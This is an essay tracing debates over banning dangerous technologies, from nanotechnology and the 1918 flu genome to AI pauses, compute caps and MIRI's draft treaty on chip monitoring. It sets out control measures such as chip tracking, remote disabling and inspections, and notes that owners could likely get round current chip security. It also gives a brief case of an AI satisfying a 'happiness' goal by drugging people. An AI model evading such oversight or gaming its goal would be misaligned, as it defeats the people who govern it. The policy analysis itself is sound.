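1. A central computer, large enough for people to see and control, holds the plans.
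2. It broadcasts simple instructions to a great many tiny constructors, for example as pulses of pressure in the surrounding fluid.
3. Each constructor carries out an instruction as it arrives and then waits for the next. It never holds the plans for what it is building.
4. When the broadcast stops, so does the building. A constructor that escapes can't copy itself, because it doesn't know how.

Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe". They point out that something similar happens inside a cell, where the nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the small structures that make proteins. But because a cell carries its own nucleus and copies it when it divides, Kurzweil thought the design impossible in biology unless engineers one day replaced DNA with something that took its instructions from outside the cell.

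The design also partly answers Vinge. A constructor with no memory for plans and almost no machinery for decoding them is smaller and simpler, and its operators can quickly switch it to making something new. A company might therefore choose the safe version for purely commercial reasons. In 2004, after Drexler and Phoenix had argued that factories did not need replicators, the Foresight Institute went further and told manufacturers not to use self-replicating machines. On Drexler's new analysis, manufacturers would lose nothing by this, because such machines would be needlessly complicated and inefficient.

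| Limit | What it would prevent | Who would have to comply | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replication in the natural environment (2000) | An escaped replicator multiplying outdoors | Everyone who designs replicators | Someone who builds one deliberately |
| Broadcast Architecture | Copying by any device cut off from its transmitter | Designers, and whoever runs the transmitter | Someone who hijacks the transmitter, builds another, or gives a device its own plans |
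| No self-replicating machines in manufacturing (2004) | Factory accidents with replicators | Manufacturers and their engineers | Someone who wants a replicator as a weapon |

These limits would do much more to prevent accidents than attacks. Yet by 2004 specialists had concluded that nobody would build a runaway replicator by accident, so the remaining danger was deliberate attack. Jacobstein admitted that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls.

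In his letter to *Wired*, which *Responses to Joy in Wired* reproduces, Kurzweil wrote that fine-grained relinquishment "won't solve these problems" by itself but would give people more time to develop defences. He had in mind technological "immune" systems for each kind of threat, regulators, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. The success of antivirus software encouraged him. He acknowledged that surveillance would threaten privacy, and mentioned the dispute at the time over Carnivore, the FBI's system for reading e-mail.

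Both of his narrow limits applied to nanotechnology, which did not yet exist in the form he feared. In 2000 he proposed no similar limits for engineered pathogens, which he considered the most immediate danger, or for intelligent machines.

### What Merkle, More and Vinge added

Merkle argued against a ban in an interview that the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes. He said that relinquishment is useless unless it is 100 per cent effective, because if it is 99.99 per cent effective, the 0.01 per cent who ignore it will be the people who develop the technology. The Foresight guidelines, which Merkle helped to revise, contain the same figures.

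Merkle's argument assumes that the 0.01 per cent can succeed alone. If a ban stopped all but one of 10,000 laboratories from working on assemblers, the last one would have to do what would otherwise have taken a whole field. Researchers have been free to work on assemblers ever since, and nobody has built one, so a lone secret laboratory would almost certainly have failed. His argument is much stronger for an invention that is cheap and nearly finished. Imperfect controls on nuclear weapons have also been worth having. Jacobstein explains this by saying that bomb materials are scarce, whereas nanotechnology could use carbon, which is everywhere.

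Merkle's percentages also apply to the guidelines. If 99.99 per cent of engineers refuse to build replicators that can live outdoors, the remaining 0.01 per cent can still build them. But under a narrow limit, unlike a ban, everyone else still understands the technology and can work on countermeasures. The case for narrow limits over a ban therefore depends heavily on whether countermeasures work. If they don't, the responsible majority's expertise is of little use against an attack, and spreading that expertise widely may make an attack more likely.

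The philosopher Max More was much ruder about Joy. In his essay for the Extropy Institute, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment a utopian fantasy, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them wealth, health and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread even of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He wrote that adding coercion would turn the fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He thought Joy should have been explicit about the methods past efforts at relinquishment had used, such as burning books and state control of science.

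More has a point, given that Joy wanted inspectors in laboratories and in cyberspace. But Kurzweil's alternative also involves a lot of monitoring, and it would be harder to police in one respect. Joy had observed that verification gets more difficult as forbidden work comes to resemble legitimate work. If all nanotechnology were illegal, an inspector would only have to find a nanotechnology laboratory to establish a violation. If only certain replicators were illegal, the inspector would have to understand every design in the building, so narrow limits can require more intrusive inspection than broad ones, even though they are easier to accept.

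Max More expected reckless developers to refuse even Kurzweil's limits. He concluded that open societies should develop technology faster, so that they would have the best of it when they needed to defend themselves, and he compared giving it up unilaterally to unilateral disarmament. This policy is riskier than Kurzweil's because it helps only if a technological lead favours the defender. More also judged one of the dangers poorly when he dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant threat compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, although Joy and Kurzweil both thought that engineered pathogens would come first.

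More described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that was already happening. He wrote that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. Most people who reject a ban do not go that far. Kurzweil argues instead that a ban would make people less safe as well as poorer and sicker.

In his letter to *Wired*, Vinge liked the idea of granularity but added that "categories of relinquishment that require nonrelinquished enforcement are probably bad". If illegal nanomachines can be detected only with better nanomachines, for example, the police have to keep the technology that everyone else has given up, and the ban concentrates the dangerous power it was meant to remove. Drexler's plan for a dominant government has this feature, as does Jacobstein's suggestion in the 2006 guidelines that treaties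 may become easier to verify "when the verifiers are more advanced than the verified".

Vinge's test is useful because it separates bans that More treats alike. A ban on uranium enrichment plants passes, because inspectors can look for a plant without owning one, but a ban on software that only more powerful software could find would fail.

### Joy and Kurzweil agree about the 1918 flu

In October 2005 Kurzweil applied his idea of narrow relinquishment to a biological example. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918, and the US government had put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) reported on 9 October that he wanted the data removed. Eight days later he and Joy jointly argued for its removal in the *New York Times*.

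Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called the publication "extremely foolish" and described the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought it more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb because the virus would be easier to make, needing no plutonium or enriched uranium, and could kill more people. They estimated that it could kill perhaps tens of millions, compared with as many as a million for a bomb in a modern city. But they did not say that knowledge alone was enough. They described synthesising the virus from scratch as "difficult, but far from impossible", which is more cautious than Joy's essay.

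The journal *Science* had required the researchers to deposit the genome as a condition of publishing their paper. Supporters of publication argued that the data would help scientists everywhere detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy replied that scientists could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might partly explain why the virus was so deadly, without releasing the complete sequence. They suggested that researchers who gave suitable security assurances might be given the rest. They also called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

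Each man had moved towards the other's position. Joy was now asking for a large defensive programme, after dismissing defences in 2000, and Kurzweil was asking scientists to keep knowledge from the public. Kurzweil's request was still consistent with his warning about driving work underground. That warning concerns what happens when responsible people stop doing research, and here they would have continued but shared the results with fewer people. The rule would also have been fairly easy to apply, since it covered one identifiable file and a handful of people who could decide whether to release it.

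They were too late, as they more or less admitted when they compared "un-publishing" the genome to getting horses back into the barn. A rule of this kind has to be in place before the data go online, so someone has to recognise a dangerous sequence in advance. Recognising the danger was simple for a virus known to have killed millions, but it would be much harder for a discovery whose uses nobody had yet thought of.

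### Kurzweil on pausing AI

Kurzweil applied the same approach to AI in April 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Kurzweil (2023) explained in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* why he had not signed. He thought the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical, and he warned that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't. He also argued that AI had tremendous benefits to offer in medicine, education and energy.

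He repeats two of his arguments from 2000, the benefits and the competition. He leaves out the underground argument, and the rivals he mentions are corporations and nations, as they were for Vinge. He was also rejecting a different proposal this time. The letter asked for a temporary halt to one activity at the most advanced laboratories, which is quite close to fine-grained relinquishment. It did not propose giving up AI, or even research on it. His complaint about vagueness is a good reason to write a better definition, but not to oppose the pause in principle. For that he had to rely on competition, which is also a problem for narrow limits if they slow anyone down.

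Kurzweil said it was possible to address the signatories' concerns "in a more tailored way", but he did not say how. He mentioned only that he had helped to draw up ethical guidelines for AI at a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. For nanotechnology he had pointed to a specific rule and design, but in his short letter he offered no equivalent for AI, where the need was by then more pressing.

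Kurzweil had a professional interest in whether AI was banned. A Cato Institute review of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes him as a principal researcher and "AI visionary" at Google. But he had opposed broad bans in much the same terms in 2000, so his job is unlikely to explain his view. A better explanation is his belief that people will merge with AI. He expects this to happen around 2045 and to multiply their mental powers millions of times. If he is right, intelligent machines need not displace humanity as Joy feared, because they will have become part of it. But merging with AI would not protect anyone from Joy's vengeful biologist, who could do the same.

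## Why early AI risk writers judged a ban on AI impossible

Kurzweil looked forward to merging with intelligent machines. The people who began to study AI risk around 2001 were more afraid of them, and thought that one badly designed AI might kill everybody. Most of them still rejected Joy's proposal of relinquishment, and one of the earliest did so in a direct reply to him.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Joy

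Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, tried to work out how to design an AI that would stay benevolent even after it had become far more intelligent than people. He called this "Friendly AI". Near the end he turned to relinquishment and wrote that he did not see "any possible means" of achieving it for AI. His argument has four steps:

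1. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, but humanity is not united enough for there to be such a "we". If it were, it could end world hunger, and a lot more easily. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI.
2. AI is a "catalytic" technology. Opponents of cloning or engineered food succeed if the technology stays rare, but opponents of AI or nanotechnology succeed only if nobody ever develops it, even once.
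3. Computing power keeps growing whatever governments decide about AI, and the more there is of it, the easier AI is to build.
4. AI therefore comes within reach of "noncompliant nations", then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". In the end it might even arise by accident.

The first step resembles Max More's complaint that six billion people would never agree. It would also imply that arms treaties are impossible, yet governments have signed them without first ending world hunger. A ban needs the agreement only of the governments whose citizens could build the technology.

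The idea of a catalytic technology partly restores the case that a ban on AI is impossible. Yudkowsky did not define the term, but he expected an AI to improve itself very quickly, so a single success would change everything. A treaty on AI might therefore fail if even one country stayed outside it, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several such countries. Merkle had made a similar argument about nanotechnology.

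Yudkowsky also anticipated proposals to stop the growth of computing power. He answered that he would first like to see the whole world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. That is a good reply to anyone who hopes great powers will disarm. But nuclear controls have kept the bomb away from every faction and lone hacker, the people who worried him most.

He also thought people keep proposing relinquishment because they flinch from a danger and want to do something, even if it makes matters worse. That may be true of some people, but it has no bearing on whether a ban would work.

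### Why he thought delay was dangerous

Yudkowsky thought a failed ban would be worse than no ban. Like Kurzweil, he expected it to drive projects into secrecy and favour careless ones. He also thought it would stop researchers from spreading what they had learned about safe design.

His argument about timing was new. He wrote that a single chip in March 2001 could do about a billion operations a second, and that this figure was doubling every couple of years. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line, far above human level but slowly sinking as computers improved. Below the line he pictured a row of peaks, one for each of the best research projects. AI would arrive when the line touched the tallest peak.

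Faster computers make AI easier to build, but they don't obviously make it easier to make AI friendly, because that takes understanding. If AI arrives early, only brilliant people can build it, and they will probably be able to make it safe too. Once computers are much faster, mediocre people can also build it. A ban that stops AI research but not the chip industry therefore means that less able people will build AI.

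This argument rests on the assumption that only computing power changes with time, but researchers could also use the extra years to learn how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky answered that a ban would cripple their work. That is plausible if the ban covers all AI research, but much less plausible if it covers only the building of powerful systems. His claim that the cleverest teams would also be the safest was a guess.

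Eugene Leitl, a participant in the same mailing-list discussions, made the case for delay to Yudkowsky in April 2001. Leitl thought that Joy was right and that people should "just hold the horses until we're ready". In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied with a numerical comparison of risks. He said Leitl would have to explain why slowing down reduces risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it increases risk. The request was fair, but Yudkowsky's strongest arguments were against giving up AI permanently, and Leitl was asking for a postponement.

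### Selective support

Yudkowsky also opposed milder regulation. An inspector could fairly easily check whether engineers had encrypted a replicator's blueprint, as the Foresight guidelines required, but not whether programmers had been honest with themselves about the motives they were giving an AI. He compared a rule requiring such honesty to a law requiring modular code, meaning code in well-separated parts. People who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He expected Congress to choose "unbreakable" rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought would not work.

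His alternative was "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you would like to see first and speeding it up. Selective support does a little good with every person who joins, whereas a ban does nothing until its supporters have enough political power to impose it. The Singularity Institute was already practising selective support by starting its own Friendly AI project and trying to persuade other projects to copy its methods.

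Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before nanotechnology because he thought a Friendly AI would help people deal with nanotechnology more than nanotechnology would help them deal with AI. Vinge had warned that competition favours unsafe machines, but Yudkowsky predicted that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the work, so a careful project would hardly fall behind.

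He admitted that this would stop being true once computers became powerful enough for crude trial-and-error methods to match careful design. A project that skipped the safety work would then win. He wrote that humanity might then survive with ten leading projects "but not a hundred". This is a serious weakness in selective support, which does nothing to limit the number of projects.

### Bostrom's condition

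The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion but was more careful about when it applies. *Existential Risks* (2002) surveyed the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom knew several people in the dispute over Joy's essay. He presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and in the acknowledgements he thanked Joy, among others, for helpful discussions.

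Bostrom wrote that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is "probably impossible" to prevent people from developing it. He thought a watertight ban would be extremely difficult in a world with many independent powers and little surveillance, at least for "technologies that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". Joy had used the same criteria to distinguish nuclear weapons from newer technologies, and Bostrom used them to judge which bans could work. An imperfectly enforced ban can be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on nanomachines that can replicate in the wild could end humanity.

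Each of Bostrom's conditions could change, so his claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's and easier to defend. He even recommended developing surveillance technology, partly because it would make regulation easier to enforce.

Bostrom did not trust bans, so he proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Under this policy, which he called differential technological development, dangerous technologies are slowed and beneficial ones are sped up, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biotechnology, governments would speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as they could. In nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many independent groups can attack. Unlike relinquishment, the policy can succeed even if every delay is temporary, as long as the defences arrive in time.

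How to apply this idea to AI is less clear. The AI researchers Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, pointed out that people often don't know which kind of progress to encourage. For example, better communication networks might give a dangerous AI more machines to break into, or they might be harder to attack.

Bostrom thought that superintelligence, a mind far better than any human's, was especially worth having early. He wrote that people would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what". Once it existed, it could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology so much that the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and the first good defences would be short. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

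The argument depended on his view of the other risks. He roughly ranked sudden extinctions by probability, putting the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Nobody has built an assembler since, so there has been much less for an early superintelligence to protect people from than he expected, although engineered diseases are still a danger. The words "no matter what" also make it a premise that nobody can stop AI, so the argument can't be used as a further reason to believe that.

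Bostrom supported using force, as a last resort, to control nanotechnology. He imagined that a laboratory had just built the first assembler, that designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and that other laboratories would soon catch up, before defences could be developed. The only option then, he wrote, would be to keep assemblers from spreading until the defences were ready. Most countries would accept limits and monitoring, and those that refused would face persuasion, then pressure, and finally force. He thought that pressing on without adequate regulation should count as an act of aggression, even if the country had attacked nobody.

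Bostrom believed that powerful states might, in an emergency, hold back a technology that needs neither rare materials nor large factories. He did not suggest doing the same with superintelligence, although he thought it too could wipe out humanity. The most likely explanation is that he saw superintelligence as a cure as well as a danger.

### Hibbard's attempt at an enforceable rule

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Singularity Institute trusted researchers far too much. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that an AI would get its goals from whoever paid for it. A corporation's AI would pursue profit and a government's would pursue power, unless a strong public movement forced them to accept regulation. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the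 $5,000 machines on researchers' desks.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they might let people create intelligence by brute force without understanding it. He argued that no rules he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the same rules themselves.

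Yudkowsky's reason is a good argument for limiting large computers. If careless people will succeed through brute force, a cap on computing power would hinder them most, because skilled people can manage with less. Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion. He had already dismissed stopping the growth of computing power as impossible.

The argument continued on the mailing list for the rest of May. On the 26th Hibbard listed three policies: prohibit AI, as Joy wanted; leave it alone; or regulate it. He too thought prohibition was impossible, because people would build outlaw AIs unless technological progress was halted everywhere. But he did not think regulation would give outlaws the advantage. Having to hide its large computers, skilled staff and network use would slow a secret project down. An official project could be enormous, and he noted that the US defence budget was about $400 billion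 a year.

Yudkowsky then issued a challenge that, he said, had defeated every advocate of AI regulation so far. He asked Hibbard to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard answered on 29 May:

1. The rule would apply to any machine that learns and can perform at least about 10¹⁵ operations a second. He chose the number to exclude machines much more intelligent than people, and called it a guess.
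2. The machine's only initial goal would be human happiness, which it would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language.
3. Any chip with more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of that power would contain a device to detect when someone had linked too many of them together. The chips would then stop working unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Another possibility was to sell such chips only to inspected computing centres.
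4. Police would look for unusual use of computers and recruit informers among the experts. Treaties would set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate inspection between countries.

In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. In the looser one, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors on their design teams. Hibbard had noticed that "Computing chips are widely available, but chip factories aren't", a point missing from Yudkowsky's list of nations, factions and hackers.

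The goal in the second step was a disaster. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could achieve it by drugging everyone, or by replacing humanity with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard answered on 30 May that a truly intelligent machine would learn that happiness involves family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. But Yudkowsky was right, because a machine can understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue the smiling faces that its makers rewarded.

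In the replies that Hibbard quoted, Yudkowsky attacked the goal and the competence of Congress, which he thought incapable of understanding how little it knew, but he did not attack the chip controls meant to enforce the plan. Hibbard himself listed ways these controls might fail. For example, someone might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations a second, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles. Hibbard had met half of the challenge, since a government could perhaps enforce his rule but shouldn't.

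Hibbard does not seem to have noticed that his plan, if it had worked, could also have enforced the prohibition he had called impossible three days earlier. Controls that can confine learning machines to a single government project can also be used to ban them entirely.

Hibbard later found the weak point in selective support as well. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), he asked how anyone would enforce the Friendly design if not through government, and whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. The question was rude but good, because without enforcement the careful project has to win the race or persuade everyone else in it.

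### From "impossible" to "difficult to enforce"

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had softened its tone. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) cited Joy as having suggested regulating and restricting AI worldwide. It replied that AI's benefits, and the competitive advantage it would give, would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce". Kurzweil and Vinge had given the same two reasons. The paper no longer used the argument about a lone hacker. The institute still put its main effort into Friendly AI, but it also wanted research on how countries could cooperate and avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

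Yudkowsky and colleagues also suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would need new insight, not just the faster hardware predicted by Moore's law. This fits badly with the 2001 argument that growing computing power alone would eventually let someone build AI in a basement, since cheaper chips don't provide the insight. But once someone has the insight, others can copy it, and the institute thought that there might by then be a glut of hardware to run it on. A treaty would therefore have to suppress an idea, which was Joy's original difficulty.

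The legal scholar John McGinnis gave a more nationalistic version in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He called both relinquishment and regulation infeasible, and wrote that because AI is so central to military power, holding it back would "empower the worst nations on earth". He wanted the government to support research on friendly AI instead. Like Kurzweil's warning about economic suicide, his argument about military power counts against a treaty only if the worst nations would cheat and get away with it.

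Sotala, who worked at the former Singularity Institute, and Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, then reviewed the debate. They used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that performs at or above human level in a wide range of fields. They found that most writers rejected broad relinquishment. One exception was the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who pointed out that China had renounced seafaring in the 1400s and Japan had given up firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. They also cited the sociologist James Hughes, who argued that a technology outlawed in one country moves to another, and that no clear line separates safe AI research from dangerous research.

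Sotala and Yampolskiy then considered restricting hardware. Anthony Berglas had proposed that governments outlaw more powerful computers, reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported in a footnote that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. They did not give his reasons, so his change of mind is hard to evaluate.

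Gwern Branwen disagreed in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), arguing that the chip industry is extremely centralised and that its factories are vulnerable to governments, though not to small groups such as terrorists. Branwen concluded that regulating the factories worldwide could delay brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). In Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, the factories would be easy to regulate, and nobody could develop them in secret.

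They concluded that relinquishment was not viable. Nobody had ever given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI for good, they wrote, and there seemed to be no theoretical reason to expect success in future. The historical point is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weak one to a pause. The theoretical point is odd, because they had just described Branwen's reason to expect success and had not answered it. They had also noted, when discussing surveillance, that advanced research tends to need large investments that outsiders might detect, although several writers thought AGI would be easy to develop unnoticed. They supported regulation in general, because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. Their survey already contained much of the case for controlling hardware, but this did not affect their conclusion about bans.

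### The assumption of cheap hardware

The AI writers took over most of what Joy's critics had said, and added some arguments of their own.

| Argument against a ban | Earlier version | What the AI writers added |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful people will do the work | Drexler and Kurzweil on nanotechnology | Little |
| Rivals will gain an advantage | Vinge, Kurzweil and More | Little |
| A ban has to be perfect | Merkle's 99.99 per cent | The idea of a "catalytic" technology, and Bostrom's exception for rare materials and large plants |
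| A ban gets harder to enforce every year | Joy's own expectation that biology would become computational | Growing computing power as the cause |
| Delay lets less able people build the technology | None | New |
| A ban gives up a means of defence | Kurzweil on defences within each field | AI as a defence against other technologies |

The distinctive arguments are those about computing power, and they assume that AI will run on cheap, common hardware. A hacker in a basement can build an AI only if it runs on computers he can buy. Yudkowsky himself wrote that nobody knew how much computing power an AI would take. He had no evidence that ordinary machines would soon be enough, though it was a natural assumption in 2001, when they were everywhere and improving fast.

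Bostrom was pessimistic about bans on technologies that need no large manufacturing plants. That was the right test, but he did not apply it to AI. Advanced chips are made in very large plants. If a few ordinary processors can produce a dangerous AI, the plants hardly matter, because the world is already full of processors. If it takes many thousands of the most advanced chips, governments have some hope of controlling AI, as they do with uranium enrichment.

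Yudkowsky's chip of 2001 performed about 10⁹ operations a second, and Hibbard set his limit at 10¹⁵, a million times higher. That is 20 doublings, so at one every two years, a hacker with a single chip would have reached the limit in about 2041. AI chips improved faster than that. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI programs use. But companies train leading AI models on many thousands of chips at a time, in data centres that can cost billions of dollars, much as Hibbard had expected.

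A lone hacker may still manage to build advanced AI, since chips keep getting cheaper and programmers keep finding ways to use fewer of them. But if that takes decades, Yudkowsky's argument shows that a ban will weaken with time, not that it is impossible from the start. He later supported a ban himself, calling in 2023 for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*.

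## The case that AI can be halted because it needs scarce hardware

Very few firms make the chips that train leading AI models, and the data centres that hold them use enough electricity to be noticeable. People who wanted AI stopped therefore began to argue that it depends on scarce hardware after all, much as nuclear weapons depend on fissile material.

### Chips as fissile material

In chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, says that digital ideas spread easily, as Joy also thought, because software costs almost nothing to copy and can readily cross borders. But a leading AI model also needs a huge amount of computing power, which Aguirre calls scarce, expensive and hard to produce, "like enriched uranium".

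The most detailed plan for using this scarcity is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The supply chain they describe is very narrow:

1. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
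2. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips.
3. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.
4. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Other firms package and test them and build them into servers.
5. The servers go to data centres. One with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, because of its size and power use, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Below 100 chips, the search gets difficult.

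Inspectors could therefore count chips at the factory and track them to the data centre. Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip plants. They admit that China is building its own supply chain. That would weaken any attempt to deny China chips, but it would not weaken a treaty that China had signed, because inspectors could monitor Chinese factories too.

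The analogy with the bomb is good but has some important gaps:

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | A few chip factories |
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Under the draft treaty, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips |
| Amount a dangerous project needs | Set mainly by physics | Falls as chips and programs improve |
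| Already in private hands | Almost none | Large stocks, bought legally |
| Remote control | Impossible | Possible in principle |

Aguirre thinks chips are easier to control than uranium because they can be managed remotely. Many phones already block unapproved operating systems and lock out thieves. An AI chip could similarly report its location, connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. Hibbard had suggested much the same in 2003. But according to Scher and colleagues, owners could probably get round the security on present chips, and a robust version might take two to five years to develop. Inspectors would have to work on site until then.

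The shrinking amount of hardware needed to train an AI is a much bigger problem. The same chip can train a better AI every year, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is no more dangerous now than it was in 1970.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 was the first large public call to stop, but it did not use the hardware argument. It asked only for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They pointed out that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, and hoped for a long "AI summer" in which people could enjoy the systems they already had. Kurzweil declined to sign the letter, and no leading laboratory paused.

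Yudkowsky didn't sign either, because he thought the letter asked for too little. Writing in TIME that month, he estimated that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and argued that nobody would be alive to learn from a failed first attempt. He wanted governments to shut down all the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later he clarified that he meant the risk of the other country retaliating, and was not proposing to use nuclear weapons.

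In 2001 Yudkowsky had seen no way to relinquish AI. The article doesn't mention this or explain what had been wrong with his reasoning, but his proposals address much of it. He remained sure that a plan requiring every country's consent would fail, but now thought a coalition of nuclear powers could impose one on the rest. The falling ceiling was his answer to the growth of computing power. He still thought a single success anywhere would be fatal, so he was prepared to have data centres bombed.

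Yudkowsky came closest to explaining the change in a note he added to the article. He wrote that he had spent twenty years looking for alternatives to this "last resort" because "I don't expect we actually have that resort". He had lost faith in those alternatives, but he still did not expect governments to adopt a ban. MIRI was slightly more optimistic in its 2024 strategy update. It had become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment (getting an AI to want what its makers intend) in time, but "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments. Scarce hardware makes the new position more practical than the old one, but neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI gave it as the reason for the change.

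In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*). In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The physicist Max Tegmark, another founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended these conditions in a debate with the policy writer Dean Ball, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

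The conditions make this an open-ended postponement of superintelligence rather than a decision to give it up for good. Eugene Leitl had asked Yudkowsky for something close to this in 2001.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues set out how such a prohibition might work. The United States and China would sign first and form an Executive Council, which acts only when both agree. A technical body would do the monitoring, roughly as the IAEA does for nuclear material. The main limits are on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

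| Training compute | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No restrictions | 16 H100s could do this in about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors, on site, both approve in writing | |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned | Meant to stop people from greatly improving models they have already downloaded |
| Any training above 10²⁴ | Banned | 16 H100s would need about two years |

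The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. Existing models could stay in use, but training another on that scale would require a special exemption, for example for medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

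Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site. Governments would register the chips by type, number and location, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

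Besides counting chips, inspectors would need to check how they are used, because a chip answering customers' questions looks just like one training a forbidden model. They would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to confirm the owner's account of it. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs far more communication than running a finished model. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

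Much of this resembles the plan Hibbard offered in 2003, when Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable rule. Yudkowsky's institute has now written fifteen articles of such rules, but left out Hibbard's plan to give the machine a goal.

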